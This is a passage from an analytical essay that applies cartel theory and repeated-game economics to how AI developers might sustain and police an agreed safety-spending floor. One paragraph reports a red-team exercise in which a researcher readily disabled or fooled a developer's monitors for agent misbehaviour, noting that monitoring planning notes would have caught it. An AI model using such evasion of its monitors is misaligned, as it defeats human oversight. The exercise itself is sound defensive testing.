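Cartels of the 1990s dealt with this problem by making members report their sales. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes two of them. The five main producers of lysine, an additive in animal feed, telephoned or mailed their sales volumes every month to an executive at Ajinomoto, one of the five. He compiled a "scorecard" and handed it out at quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less. The citric acid cartel also collected figures monthly, and Swiss auditors checked them.

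Harrington and Montero's *Cartel Sales Dynamics when Monitoring for Compliance is More Frequent than Punishment* (2014) points out that cartels often checked sales more frequently than they enforced quotas. Members of the lysine cartel could exceed their share in one month if they made up for it within the quarter.

| Cartel | How often members compared sales | When they corrected excess sales |
|---|---|---|
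| Lysine | Monthly reports, quarterly meetings | Quarterly |
| Citric acid | Monthly reports | The following year |
| Vitamins | Quarterly meetings | Quarterly |

Cartel members did not always report honestly. Cheil, another lysine producer, told the European Commission that it had given the other members misleading figures, and Ajinomoto, which kept the scorecards, hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. Harrington and Skrzypacz nevertheless judge the lysine agreement largely successful, and production in the citric acid cartel stayed very close to plan.

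The citric acid cartel managed this even though a member that oversold early in one year might not have to make compensating purchases from the other members until the next. This may have worked partly because the purchases returned the extra sales to the other members, so the cheating member gained little from the delay. AI developers would find that hard to copy because a developer cannot give back the head start it gained by cutting safety.

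The vitamin cartels offer a direct test of the lag condition. In the 1990s the Swiss company Roche and 20 other producers fixed sales in 16 categories of vitamins. *Measuring the Incentive to Collude* (Igami and Sugaya, 2017) uses court and expert documents to estimate what members earned by complying (C), what they could have earned by cheating (D), and what they would have earned in open competition (N). Members exchanged sales records at quarterly meetings and checked them against government statistics, so in the model a cheating member earns the higher profit for three months before the others respond.

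The cartels for vitamin A, vitamin E, beta carotene and vitamin C all had a three-month detection lag. The first three lasted until the American government prosecuted them in 1999, and Igami and Sugaya find that none of their members would have gained by cheating. The vitamin C cartel collapsed in 1995, after growing Chinese exports and weaker demand than expected had sharply reduced Roche's incentive to comply.

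A short detection lag did not save the vitamin C cartel, because its members had too little left to lose. The running example has a similar limit. With a three-month lag and h = 0.5, C can fall from 10 to about 5.7 before a developer gains by cutting. Below that, faster detection helps little unless something also raises the payoff from keeping the floor.

### How long a developer could hide a cut

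Cartel members counted tons, and customs offices or auditors could check the count. AI developers, however, do most of their safety work on models that nobody outside the company has seen. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

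Six weeks is a small part of the 14 months that the running example allows, but it is a minimum for one model, and it starts only when the model is ready for use. A developer that neglected safety work during training would also have hidden the cut throughout training. Even after seeing the finished model, rivals would have to work out how much testing went into it.

Outside evaluators sometimes get access earlier. miclchen notes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI systems, received access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. This was apparently the longest documented access period among recent models. Such access begins near the end of development, so it does little to reveal an early cut.

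METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer to the kind of review that a floor needs. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed the companies as a whole, on a schedule that did not depend on any release. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR's *Featured Research* dates publication to 19 May, nine weeks after the period the report covers.

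METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. Suppose that round started on 1 November and also took three months from start to publication. A developer that cut on 17 March, the day after the first assessment ended, would have ten and a half months before its rivals could read about it. If the rivals then took another three months to respond, L would be thirteen and a half months, only just within the tolerable lag at h = 0.5.

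Even this assumes that the report would identify the developer, which METR did not set out to do. The companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. Any company could also have left the pilot unannounced before approving its information for the report. The report would have shown a rival how serious the risks were across the industry, but not necessarily which developer had spent too little on reducing them.

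A developer's own safety report may reach rivals sooner, but the developer decides when to publish it. If the report comes out two months after the model, it adds two months to the wait. If it never comes out, the wait could go on indefinitely, because a developer with something to hide can always say that the report is on its way. If the developers have agreed on a deadline, they could treat a missing report as a breach in itself and start their response the day after it passes.

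### Embedded evaluators

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a more permanent arrangement in which independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, they could see internal systems, training processes and safety practices, check that the company follows its own protocols, and report incidents as they happen. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks.

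An evaluator with this access could notice within days that a company had moved its safety staff to another project or shortened a round of tests, so the wait for the next review would almost disappear. Confirming a breach would also be quicker, because the evaluator could read the logs and question the people involved instead of sending requests to the company's lawyers. If confirmation took two months instead of six and the response took three, L would be five months.

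A lag of five months passes easily at h = 0.5 and still passes at h = 1. It also lets developers rely less on trust, because grim trigger requires 76% confidence in a rival when the lag is a year but only 21% when it is five months. At h = 2 the lag would have to be a month shorter, and evaluators cannot shorten the three months of it that rivals take to respond.

METR has tried this kind of access on a small scale. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks and tested the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors had also covered the notes made while planning. An outsider with access only to the finished model could hardly have discovered either fact. But the exercise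 tested only one safeguard for a limited time, and it did not audit how much Anthropic spends on safety.

Anthropic could commit to embedded evaluators on its own because the step requires no agreement between competitors. Holland & Knight reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined Amodei's call on the day he published it. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. It is unclear from the commitment, as thezvi reads it in Anthropic's registration document, whether any evaluators had started work by the November listing. The pledges do not shorten L until evaluators start work.

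Evaluators also have to be free to tell rivals what they find. The lag ends when rivals respond, so an evaluator who discovers a breach in a week but needs the company's permission to disclose it has not shortened the lag. METR acknowledged in its Frontier Risk Report that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. The developers could reduce this pressure by agreeing that evaluators will publish a single fact by a fixed date, namely whether the company has kept the floor. They could also agree that a company breaks the agreement if it sends its evaluators away.

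Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes METR's call for third-party assessments that are "sufficiently frequent". Assessments are frequent enough to sustain a floor if the wait between them, plus the time to confirm and respond, is no longer than L*.

### Whole-lab inspection and compute records

AI Frontiers' guest commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further and proposes that the United States and China send inspectors into each other's AI companies. Under "whole-lab inspection", the inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centres and could read, but not change, company messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. According to the commentary, many companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, and AI agents could search this material for possible violations.

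The inspectors have access similar to that of embedded evaluators, but they work for the other side. They don't have to ask what they may disclose, so the time between discovering a breach and informing the rival could fall to almost nothing. Developers also have more to fear from this access because the inspectors work for a rival, and anyone who can read a company's code can learn how to copy its models. If that harm were large enough, it would lower C for everyone and make the floor harder to sustain. AI Frontiers replies that the companies' secrets leak anyway, through staff who change jobs and through espionage. That may be true of ideas staff remember, but access to the whole code base would surely reveal more.

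Inspectors can only watch the laboratories they know about. To find hidden ones, AI Frontiers suggests requiring the leading chip producers to hand over production and sales records, and comparing these with the computing power that known projects declare. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check. The commentary argues that the method is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips.

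Harrington and Skrzypacz explain that if cartel members know how much the whole market bought, a false sales report makes the reported sales add up to the wrong total. Everyone then knows that somebody lied, though not who. A reliable count of chips would expose false reports by AI developers in the same way, and sales records might also show where the missing chips went.

Chip records do not show how a declared data centre uses its chips, however. If the floor is a share of compute, a developer can break it by moving chips from safety tests to training, without buying or hiding any. Only someone who can read the company's job logs would notice. For a floor of this kind, chip records can shorten the search for a secret project, but evaluators or inspectors must check how declared chips are used.

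## Noisy evidence of compliance

Reviewers may report a breach that didn't happen, perhaps because a company lost some test records, and they may miss a real one. The false-alarm rate, a, is the chance that a quarterly review reports a breach when both developers have kept the floor. The detection rate, b, is the chance that it reports one when a developer has cut. Accurate accounts don't guarantee a high b, since a developer can spend the agreed sum on safety work of little value.

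Assume for now that both developers see the same report and have no other evidence. To separate the effect of noise from the effect of delay, assume also that they respond as soon as the report comes out.

### What errors do to grim trigger

Suppose both developers cut forever after the first report of a breach, whether or not it is true. Let V be the average payoff from keeping the floor under this arrangement. A developer gets C this quarter. The arrangement then survives with probability 1 − a, and otherwise each developer gets N from then on, so

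V = (1 − δ)C + δ[(1 − a)V + aN].

Subtracting N from both sides and rearranging gives

V − N = (1 − δ)(C − N) / [1 − δ(1 − a)].

A developer that cuts for one quarter gains D − C in that quarter and raises the chance of punishment from a to b. Cutting does not pay if

(1 − δ)(D − C) ≤ δ(b − a)(V − N).

Substituting for V − N turns this into

δ[(b − a)(C − N) + (1 − a)(D − C)] ≥ D − C.

In the running example D − C and C − N are both 6, and the condition becomes

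δ ≥ 1 / (1 + b − 2a).

With perfect reviews (a = 0, b = 1) the threshold is 0.5, as before. Errors raise it.

| False-alarm rate a | Detection rate b | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

The quarterly δ in the running example is 0.86, so the floor holds even when reviews are quite poor. In the last row, however, no δ below 1 is enough, so even developers who cared about the distant future almost as much as the present would cut safety below the floor.

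False alarms do more damage than missed breaches. They narrow the gap between b and a that makes cutting riskier than keeping, and they also make the floor less worth protecting, because it will probably collapse anyway. In the running example, lowering a by one percentage point helps as much as raising b by two.

Even when the condition holds, grim trigger substantially lowers payoffs if reports are noisy. With a = 0.1, a false alarm ends the floor after ten quarters on average, and the floor has only a 12% chance of lasting five years. Each developer's average payoff is 7.7, compared with 10 under perfect reviews.

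### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Developers can do better by punishing for a limited time. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel could do this. Its members see only the market price, not each other's output, and the price falls both when a member overproduces and when demand is weak. They agree on a "trigger price". If the price drops below it, then for a fixed number of periods every member produces as much as it would without a cartel, and afterward they all restrict output again.

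In this equilibrium no member ever oversells, and every member knows it. When the price drops, they all understand that weak demand was the cause, but they still start a price war. If they ignored low prices, any member could oversell without consequences, and all of them would. No member gains by staying out of the war, because its best reply to rivals who are producing freely is to produce freely too.

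A safety floor with noisy reviews works the same way. Let x be the amount by which a report of a breach lowers each developer's average payoff from then on. The payoff from keeping is

V = (1 − δ)C + δ(V − ax),

and cutting does not pay if (1 − δ)(D − C) ≤ δ(b − a)x. The mildest sufficient punishment makes the two sides equal. Putting that x into the equation for V gives

V = C − a(D − C) / (b − a).

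With a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, the most that each developer can average if a report leads to punishment for both is 10 − 0.6/0.5, or 8.8. The formula no longer contains the discount factor, so only better evidence, not extra patience, would recover the missing 1.2.

The punishment in the running example is a spell in which both developers cut. If it lasts T quarters, it lowers the average payoff by x = (1 − δ^T)(V − N), and cutting does not pay if

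1 − δ^T ≥ (1 − δ) / [δ(b − 2a)].

At δ = 0.86 the right-hand side is 0.40. The left-hand side is 0.36 for a punishment lasting three quarters and 0.45 for one lasting four, so the shortest sufficient punishment is four quarters. The average payoff is then 8.7, slightly below the maximum because four quarters is a little more punishment than the condition requires.

The developers keep the floor for ten quarters on average, then spend four below it as punishment, so they are racing 29% of the time even though nobody has broken the agreement. If a developer shortened the punishment to three quarters to be lenient, its rival would have a reason to drop below the floor.

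Green and Porter thought that American railways in the 1880s fitted their model well. The railways had a freight cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, and Porter used its records in a separate study to estimate its price wars. Green and Porter report that his estimates are close to the figures for a hypothetical industry with a 2.5% chance each week of a ten-week price war. Such an industry would have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of its time in price wars.

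They call the railway evidence presumptive, and it is weakened by a difference between the cartel and their model. The model assumes that members have only shared information such as the price and cannot tell who cheated. But Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* that the railway cartel also collected each member's market share.

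In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars keep a cartel together, whereas economists had usually taken a price war as a sign that a cartel was breaking down. Likewise, a year in which every AI developer dropped below an agreed safety floor would not prove that the agreement had failed or that anyone had cheated.

### Incidents as the only evidence

Without audits, rivals might learn about a cut only when something goes wrong, such as a model damaging a customer's systems. Suppose that incidents happen at a rate of 0.2 a year while both developers keep the floor and 0.8 a year once one of them cuts, and that both cut forever after any incident.

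While the floor lasts, keeping it is worth 6 a year more than racing. The developer discounts this advantage at ρ and also expects to lose it to a chance incident at a rate of 0.2, so it is worth 6/(ρ + 0.2) in total. Cutting gains 6 a year and raises the yearly risk of losing that sum by 0.6. The floor holds if

6 ≤ 0.6 × 6 / (ρ + 0.2),

which means that ρ must be at most 0.4. In the running example ρ is 0.6, so the floor fails. With r = 0.1, the developers would have to expect the rivalry to last more than three years on average.

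They cannot fix this with a harsher race, because the race is already permanent, but a more effective floor would help. If keeping the floor reduced the incident rate to 0.1 a year, while cutting still raised the rate to 0.8, the floor would hold for ρ up to 0.6, which is just enough.

Rare disasters are much less useful as evidence. Suppose a developer has 0.02 incidents a year if it complies and 0.08 if it cuts, so cutting still makes an incident four times as likely. The floor then holds only if ρ is at most 0.04, because a developer could cut for twelve years on average before anything happened. Near misses and minor failures are therefore worth recording even if they do no harm, because they happen often enough to deter cutting.

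### When more frequent reviews do harm

If reviews are error-free, reviewing more often can only help, because it shortens the detection lag. But a monthly review draws on a third as much evidence as a quarterly one, and when evidence is noisy, the loss of evidence can outweigh the benefit of faster detection.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) distinguishes three changes: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which players cannot change their actions, and a shorter wait before they receive the accumulated information. All three have the same effect if players observe each other perfectly, but their effects differ if the information is noisy.

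Much then depends on whether the signal is good or bad news. Incidents are bad news, because cutting safety makes them more frequent. Developers can respond to each incident as soon as it happens and ignore the quiet days. Sannikov and Skrzypacz, summarising the 1991 paper, say that some cooperation can survive in this case however often players act.

Evidence that appears when developers comply is harder to use than evidence that appears when they cheat. Suppose two developers run a joint testing programme that produces an average of six useful findings a year if both keep the floor, and 1.5 if either cuts. Reviewers report a breach whenever a review period passes without a finding. With quarterly reviews, the chance of a breach report is 22% if both keep the floor (a) and 69% if either cuts (b), and the floor holds if the discount factor δ is at least 0.81. With monthly reviews, a rises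 to 61% and b to 88%. Months without findings are then so common, even when both comply, that punishing them would destroy too much of the value of cooperation, and the floor cannot hold however patient the developers are.

Other evidence changes gradually, like a market price or an index of test results. Sannikov and Skrzypacz study this case with two firms that sell the same product and see a noisy price. They prove that collusion is impossible if information arrives continuously, without sudden events, the firms can respond to it quickly, and the signal depends only on their total output. As the time between decisions shrinks, the best profits the firms can sustain fall to what they would earn with no agreement.

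Suppose, for example, that reviewers add up a safety index over each review period, and that over a year a cut lowers the total by two standard deviations of its random variation. The effect of a cut grows in proportion to time, but random variation grows only with the square root of time. A cut therefore lowers the total by one standard deviation over a quarter and by 0.58 over a month. The table assumes that developers cannot change their safety effort between reviews, and it uses the cut-off score that makes the floor easiest to sustain under each schedule.

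| Time between reviews | a | b | Lowest δ | δ in the running example | Does the floor hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 9% | 74% | 0.64 | 0.55 | No |
| Six months | 12% | 59% | 0.738 | 0.741 | Barely |
| A quarter | 12% | 42% | 0.84 | 0.86 | Yes |
| A month | 7% | 18% | 0.96 | 0.95 | No |
| A week | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.999 | 0.989 | No |

Yearly reviews let a developer that cheats keep its gains for too long. Monthly reviews are too noisy, because developers have to decide each month whether to start a race, and one unlucky month may be enough to trigger it. A quarterly review can balance a bad month against two good ones.

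The developers therefore need to withhold information as well as gather it. If they could see the index and change their effort every day, a developer that scored well in January could safely cut its safety effort in February and March. They can prevent this by fixing their safety budgets for the quarter and asking reviewers to withhold interim scores. Embedded evaluators could still collect evidence continuously and immediately report conclusive evidence of a violation, such as a cancelled testing programme.

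The lysine cartel faced a version of this problem. Its members first tried to collude by setting a target price and watching whether the market met it. Sannikov and Skrzypacz report that this failed, with members blaming one another for low prices but unable to establish who was responsible. The members later shared monthly sales figures for each company, which let them judge a whole month of sales at once and see which company had made them.

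In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo tested the timing effect in a laboratory with noisy prices, varying how long subjects had to wait before changing their output. The ability to react quickly no longer helped subjects collude once information was noisy.

### Knowing who cut

Joint punishment is wasteful because it hurts innocent developers along with the cheat, and after a false alarm all of them are innocent. If the evidence shows who probably fell below the safety floor, the others can shift payoffs from that developer to themselves. A mistaken punishment then moves money between developers instead of making them all poorer.

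*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) shows that the folk theorem can hold even when players never observe each other's actions directly. The main condition is that, for some choices of actions, no deviation by one player produces the same pattern of public evidence as a deviation by another.

An industry-wide count of incidents fails this condition if a cut by either developer raises the count by the same amount. Separate audits of each developer can meet the condition. Very patient developers could then average close to 10 each instead of 8.8, even though the audits would be no more accurate than before. Developers who expect the rivalry to end within a few years may gain much less.

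All of this requires everyone to see the same evidence. Developers may each rely on their own sources, such as a former employee of a rival or a test they ran on its model. Economists call this private monitoring. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette compared it experimentally with shared evidence in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), and explained in a 2015 working paper why it is so difficult in theory.

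Suppose developer A is certain that developer B is keeping the floor, and then hears a rumour that B has cut safety below it. A must conclude that the rumour is false. If A cut its own safety in response, B would probably see signs of it and retaliate, so A does better to ignore the rumour. But if A ignores every rumour, B can cut safety without fear of retaliation. Aoyagi and colleagues explain that cooperation in equilibrium requires each player to adjust its leniency very precisely, so that the other has a reason to cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. That usually means acting partly at random, which a company's board would find hard to approve.

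Developers can avoid the problem by giving their private evidence to a common reviewer who announces one verdict. The verdict may still be wrong, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all start and end a punishment together.

### Noise in the laboratory

People handle noisy evidence better than the theory of private monitoring suggests. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 subjects play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer sometimes reversed their choices (one in eight in the main treatments). After each round the game continued with probability 7/8. Subjects learned when the computer had reversed their own choice, but not whether a partner's defection was deliberate.

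A subject who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained between 3 and 8, depending on the treatment. In the treatment with the smallest benefit, the only equilibrium was constant defection, and subjects cooperated 32% of the time. In the other treatments, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time.

The researchers also varied the error rate while keeping the benefit at 8 points.

| Chance that the computer reverses a choice | Share of cooperative choices |
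|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 1/16 | 82% |
| 1/8 | 59% |

A little noise did not visibly reduce cooperation, but doubling the error rate from 1/16 to 1/8 reduced it by more than a quarter. This suggests that reviewers need not be perfect, although the error rate at which cooperation drops surely depends on the payoffs.

Subjects responded to noise by being more lenient. In the noisy games where cooperation was an equilibrium, they cooperated in 63% to 77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in games without noise. Many punished only after two defections in a row. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones. Still, a substantial number of subjects in every treatment seem to have defected constantly, and no single strategy accounted for more than 30% of play. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*,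 an entry in its replication database, lists one replication of the study, from 2016, which was successful.

Aoyagi and colleagues ran three treatments with the same expected payoffs and changed only what subjects could see. Each game had a 10% chance of ending after every round. One group saw their partners' choices exactly. A second group saw signals that were correct 90% of the time, and both partners saw both signals. In a third group, each subject saw only the signal about their partner. Cooperation was about as common with these private signals as in the other two treatments. Subjects were more lenient when signals were noisy, and those with private signals were slower to return to cooperation after a punishment than those with shared signals.

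These results are encouraging for developers who cannot agree on a common reviewer. But the subjects knew exactly how often signals were wrong, while a developer that hears a rumour about its rival has to guess how reliable the rumour is.

Developers can build the subjects' leniency into an agreement by requiring a second audit to confirm any reported breach before anyone responds. If each audit has a = 0.1 and b = 0.6 and their errors are independent, both report a breach 1% of the time when nobody has cut and 36% of the time when somebody has. The best average payoff under joint punishment rises from 8.8 to 9.8, while the lowest δ rises only from 0.71 to 0.75. This works if the second audit finishes in the same quarter and doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, so a second audit adds little if both auditors rely on the same faulty log.

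### Which signals to rely on

The loss from false alarms under joint punishment is a(D − C)/(b − a), or equivalently (D − C)/(b/a − 1). For given payoffs, it depends only on the ratio b/a, which measures how many times as likely a signal is after a cut as without one. In the running example, the ratio must exceed 2 for the floor to be worth more than the developers lose to false alarms. Even with a high ratio, a signal that rarely appears deters only very patient developers.

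The table ranks five kinds of evidence. The figures for audits and incidents come from the examples above, and the rest are guesses chosen to illustrate the differences.

| Signal in a given quarter | a | b | b/a | Lowest δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with access to internal records | 10% | 60% | 6 | 0.71 |
| Missing or poor published evaluation | 5% | 20% | 4 | 0.91 |
| Incident | 4.9% | 18.1% | 3.7 | 0.92 |
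| Unusual departures of safety staff | 20% | 35% | 1.8 | None |
| Unexpectedly fast release | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | None |

At a quarterly δ of 0.86, only the audit sustains the floor by itself. It measures what the developers promised and identifies who fell short. Most of its errors come from vague definitions, such as the definition of safety compute. Developers can tighten these definitions before any of them has a breach to defend.

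Published evaluations also identify the developer, but the developer chooses what to test and how to describe the results. A company that has cut its safety spending will probably save on work that outsiders can't see and keep publishing. A missing report is therefore stronger evidence of a cut than a reassuring report is of compliance. Evaluations and incidents rank close together as evidence, and their order could reverse if incidents were more common than the example assumes.

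A developer with more customers will have more incidents, and one that looks hard for failures will report more of them than one that doesn't. Punishing developers for reported incidents could therefore penalise those that are keeping the floor. Rivals should count only incidents that come to light whether or not the developer reports them, or adjust for how much people use each model.

Safety staff know more about a cut in safety work than any outsider, but they also leave for better pay or to start their own companies, so a wave of resignations is weak evidence of a cut. A departing researcher who names a specific test the company skipped gives rivals a claim they can check.

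Release speed is the weakest signal of compliance, because better research or more chips can also lead to an early release. It would be a much stronger signal if the floor were a minimum testing period and auditors confirmed when training ended.

Combining weak signals does not solve the problem. If developers punished only when a poor evaluation coincided with unusual departures, and these signals were independent, the ratio would rise to 7. But both would appear in only 7% of the quarters after a cut, and the lowest δ would be 0.95. Weak signals are more useful as reasons to bring an audit forward, because a mistaken audit wastes a few weeks of work, while a mistaken punishment starts a year of racing.

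## Punishments that developers would carry out

Evidence of a cut deters developers only if a punishment follows. In the running example, the punishment has been a permanent race, which gives each developer N = 4 a year. Developers may have harsher punishments available, or may decide when the punishment is due that they would rather not race.

### How severe a punishment has to be

Let P be the average yearly payoff that a developer can expect once its rivals respond to a cut. Putting P in place of N in the two earlier conditions gives

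δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

L* = (1/ρ) · ln[(D − P) / (D − C)].

| Punishment payoff P | Lowest δ | Tolerable lag L* at ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 20 months |
| 1 | 0.40 | 18 months |
| 4 | 0.50 | 14 months |
| 8 | 0.75 | under 6 months |

Making the punishment more severe has diminishing returns. Lowering P from 8 to 4 adds about eight months to the tolerable lag, and lowering it from 4 to 0 adds less than six.

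Faster detection allows milder punishments. With quarterly reviews and a total lag of twelve months, P can be no higher than 5.1. With embedded evaluators and a lag of five months, P can be as high as 8.3, so a developer that cheats needs to lose only 1.7 of its annual payoff of 10.

If developers can only keep or cut, P cannot fall below 4. A payoff of 1 requires a sanction in addition to the race, such as a fine or the loss of a supplier.

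### Short and harsh punishments

A permanent race would also harm the developers who use it as a punishment. The economist Dilip Abreu showed in *Extremal Equilibria of Oligopolistic Supergames* (1986) that the most severe symmetric punishments for a cartel can take a simple two-phase form, which he called stick and carrot. All the firms suffer badly for a short time, then return to cooperation.

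Suppose that AI developers could do something worse to each other than race, such as giving their models away to take each other's customers. If each gets S in a year of this and they then return to the floor, the punishment payoff is

P = (1 − δ)S + δC.

With the yearly δ of 0.55, a single year in which each developer loses 3.3 (S = −3.3) makes P equal to 4, which is as severe a punishment as racing forever. If each loses 10 that year, P falls to about 1.

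In Abreu's scheme, the innocent developer has a reason to join the price war even though it loses 10, because refusing restarts the punishment. If a developer that stays out gets R that year, refusing is worth (1 − δ)R + δP, while taking part is worth P. Taking part is at least as good as long as R is no more than P. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the same incentive, in which firms inflict punishments that hurt themselves because failing to punish would delay the reward at the end.

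The reward that follows the price war matters as much as the price war itself. In a passage quoted in the blog post *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010), Abreu writes that this second phase is the most attractive collusive arrangement that firms can credibly offer when they use these punishments. If staying out of the price war pays 0, developers who expect 10 a year afterwards would accept a loss of up to 12.2 in the year of the price war, and developers who expect 12 would accept up to 14.6. A more valuable floor therefore also makes harsher threats believable.

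*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) extended the idea beyond cartels and symmetric punishments. Each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium, and threatening a player with it deters at least as much as any other credible threat. Abreu calls the set of these worst equilibria an optimal penal code. The players need one plan for normal times and one punishment plan for each player. They use a player's punishment plan after any deviation by that player, including a refusal to punish someone else. Three developers would therefore need four plans.

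In Abreu's words, there is no need to "make the punishment fit the crime", so a developer can face the same severe punishment for any violation. This approach depends on accurate evidence, because false alarms would trigger severe punishments when no developer had violated the safety floor.

### The temptation to forgive

In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no developer gains by backing out of a punishment alone, but developers might still gain by backing out together. In the running example, each developer gets 4 a year once a race has started, and each would get 10 if they agreed to forget the breach. A developer that expects such an agreement has little to fear from a breach, because it gets 16 a year until its rivals find out and 10 a year from then on.

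Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that players who can talk to each other would carry out threats that hurt both sides. They argue that players who believe cooperation can last will not give it up just because one of them cheated once. Abreu's stick-and-carrot punishment has the same weakness, because during the bad year both developers would prefer to skip ahead to the cooperation that follows.

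Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players would never all do better by switching from what it prescribes now to what it prescribes after some other history. Grim trigger fails this test, but constant cutting passes because it prescribes the same thing after every history, so the players have nothing better to switch to.

Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma can also pass this test if the punishment hurts only the offender. The offender cooperates for several rounds while the other player defects, and then both cooperate again. In the running example, the offender keeps the floor and gets 0, while its rival cuts and gets 16. The rival earns 6 a year more than it would by forgiving, so it has no reason to negotiate an end to the punishment. The offender accepts the punishment because refusing would get it only 4 and restart the punishment.

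If this penance lasts for a time T, the offender's average payoff is 10e^(−ρT). A cut that rivals answer after six months requires almost five months of penance, and one they answer after a year requires almost fourteen. An offender will not accept more than about eighteen months, because beyond that it does better by cutting permanently. The tolerable lag is therefore still fourteen months. The one-sided penance does not deter longer cuts than grim trigger does, but the innocent developer has a reason to insist on it.

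This remedy is awkward for a safety floor because the innocent developer spends the penance below the floor. But it leaves one developer above the floor instead of none, and it gives the innocent developer time to catch up. The innocent developer cannot keep to the floor throughout the penance, because an offender that defied its penance would then get 16 instead of 4, and restarting the penance would no longer deter it.

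The prisoner's dilemma is also a favourable case. When Farrell and Maskin apply their test to two firms that compete on price, maximum joint profits pass only if each firm gets at least almost a third of them. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, no outcome better than the single-round one passes.

The strength of the objection depends on how much companies let the past influence their decisions. Farrell and Maskin concede that if history had no influence on what players do, no threat could work and repetition could not sustain cooperation. They hold that history can determine which of several outcomes the players choose, but cannot keep them in one they all dislike. A chief executive who has publicly promised to retaliate might still feel bound by the promise.

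### Fines and deposits

A fine hurts the offender without requiring anyone to do less safety work. Suppose a developer that cuts must pay F when its rivals respond, and the race follows as before. Cutting does not pay if

[D(1 − e^(−ρL)) + N·e^(−ρL)] / ρ − F·e^(−ρL) ≤ C/ρ.

Solving for F gives

F ≥ [(D − C)e^(ρL) − (D − N)] / ρ.

A lag of 18 months is too long for the race alone to deter a cut, so F must be at least 4.6, or about five and a half months of the payoff under the floor.

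This still relies on a race that both developers would like to call off. If they want the fine to replace the race and the floor to resume at once, the fine must also make up for the lost deterrent. The race would lower the offender's payoff by (C − N)/ρ, or 10, so the fine F must rise by 10.

| Detection lag | F if a race follows | F if the floor resumes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 0 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 0 | 8.2 |
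| 18 months | 4.6 | 14.6 |
| 24 months | 13.2 | 23.2 |

A rival that receives the fine has no reason to waive it, but the offender must still be willing to pay. If refusing would start a permanent race, the offender will pay up to 10, the amount it would lose from the race. A fine of 10 is just enough to deter a violation when the lag is fourteen months. Longer lags require a larger fine than an offender would voluntarily pay, so fines alone cannot extend L* either.

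Deposits can serve as a punishment because each developer hands over the money before it is tempted to cut safety. With a lag of 18 months, each developer could place 4.6 with a bank in advance. An offender would lose its deposit whatever it did next, and would then pay another 10 to keep its rival from racing.

Unlike any form of retaliation by rivals, a deposit can also outlast the rivalry. The formula assumes that an offender escapes the fine if the interaction ends before anyone discovers the cut, and at h = 0.5 there is about an even chance that it ends within 18 months. If the bank held the money until a final review, even after one developer had won or been taken over, the 4.6 would fall to 2.2.

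Such a deposit still depends on a court being ready to make the bank honour its contract, so it is not purely self-enforcing. But the court would only have to read the reviewer's verdict, without judging what counts as adequate safety work. The reviewer has to be independent, because a rival that stands to receive the money would gain from a false accusation.

Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) study games in which players can make voluntary payments to each other and the situation may change from round to round. They find that any payoffs the players can reach in equilibrium with public evidence can also be reached with a simple arrangement, in which play follows a stationary pattern in normal times and a stick-and-carrot penal code deals with deviations.

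### What cartels did about cheating

Like AI developers, cartels have had to choose between retaliation and payment. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews studies of hundreds of cartels. The average duration in the large samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, but many cartels broke up in less than a year, while others lasted five to ten years and a few lasted decades.

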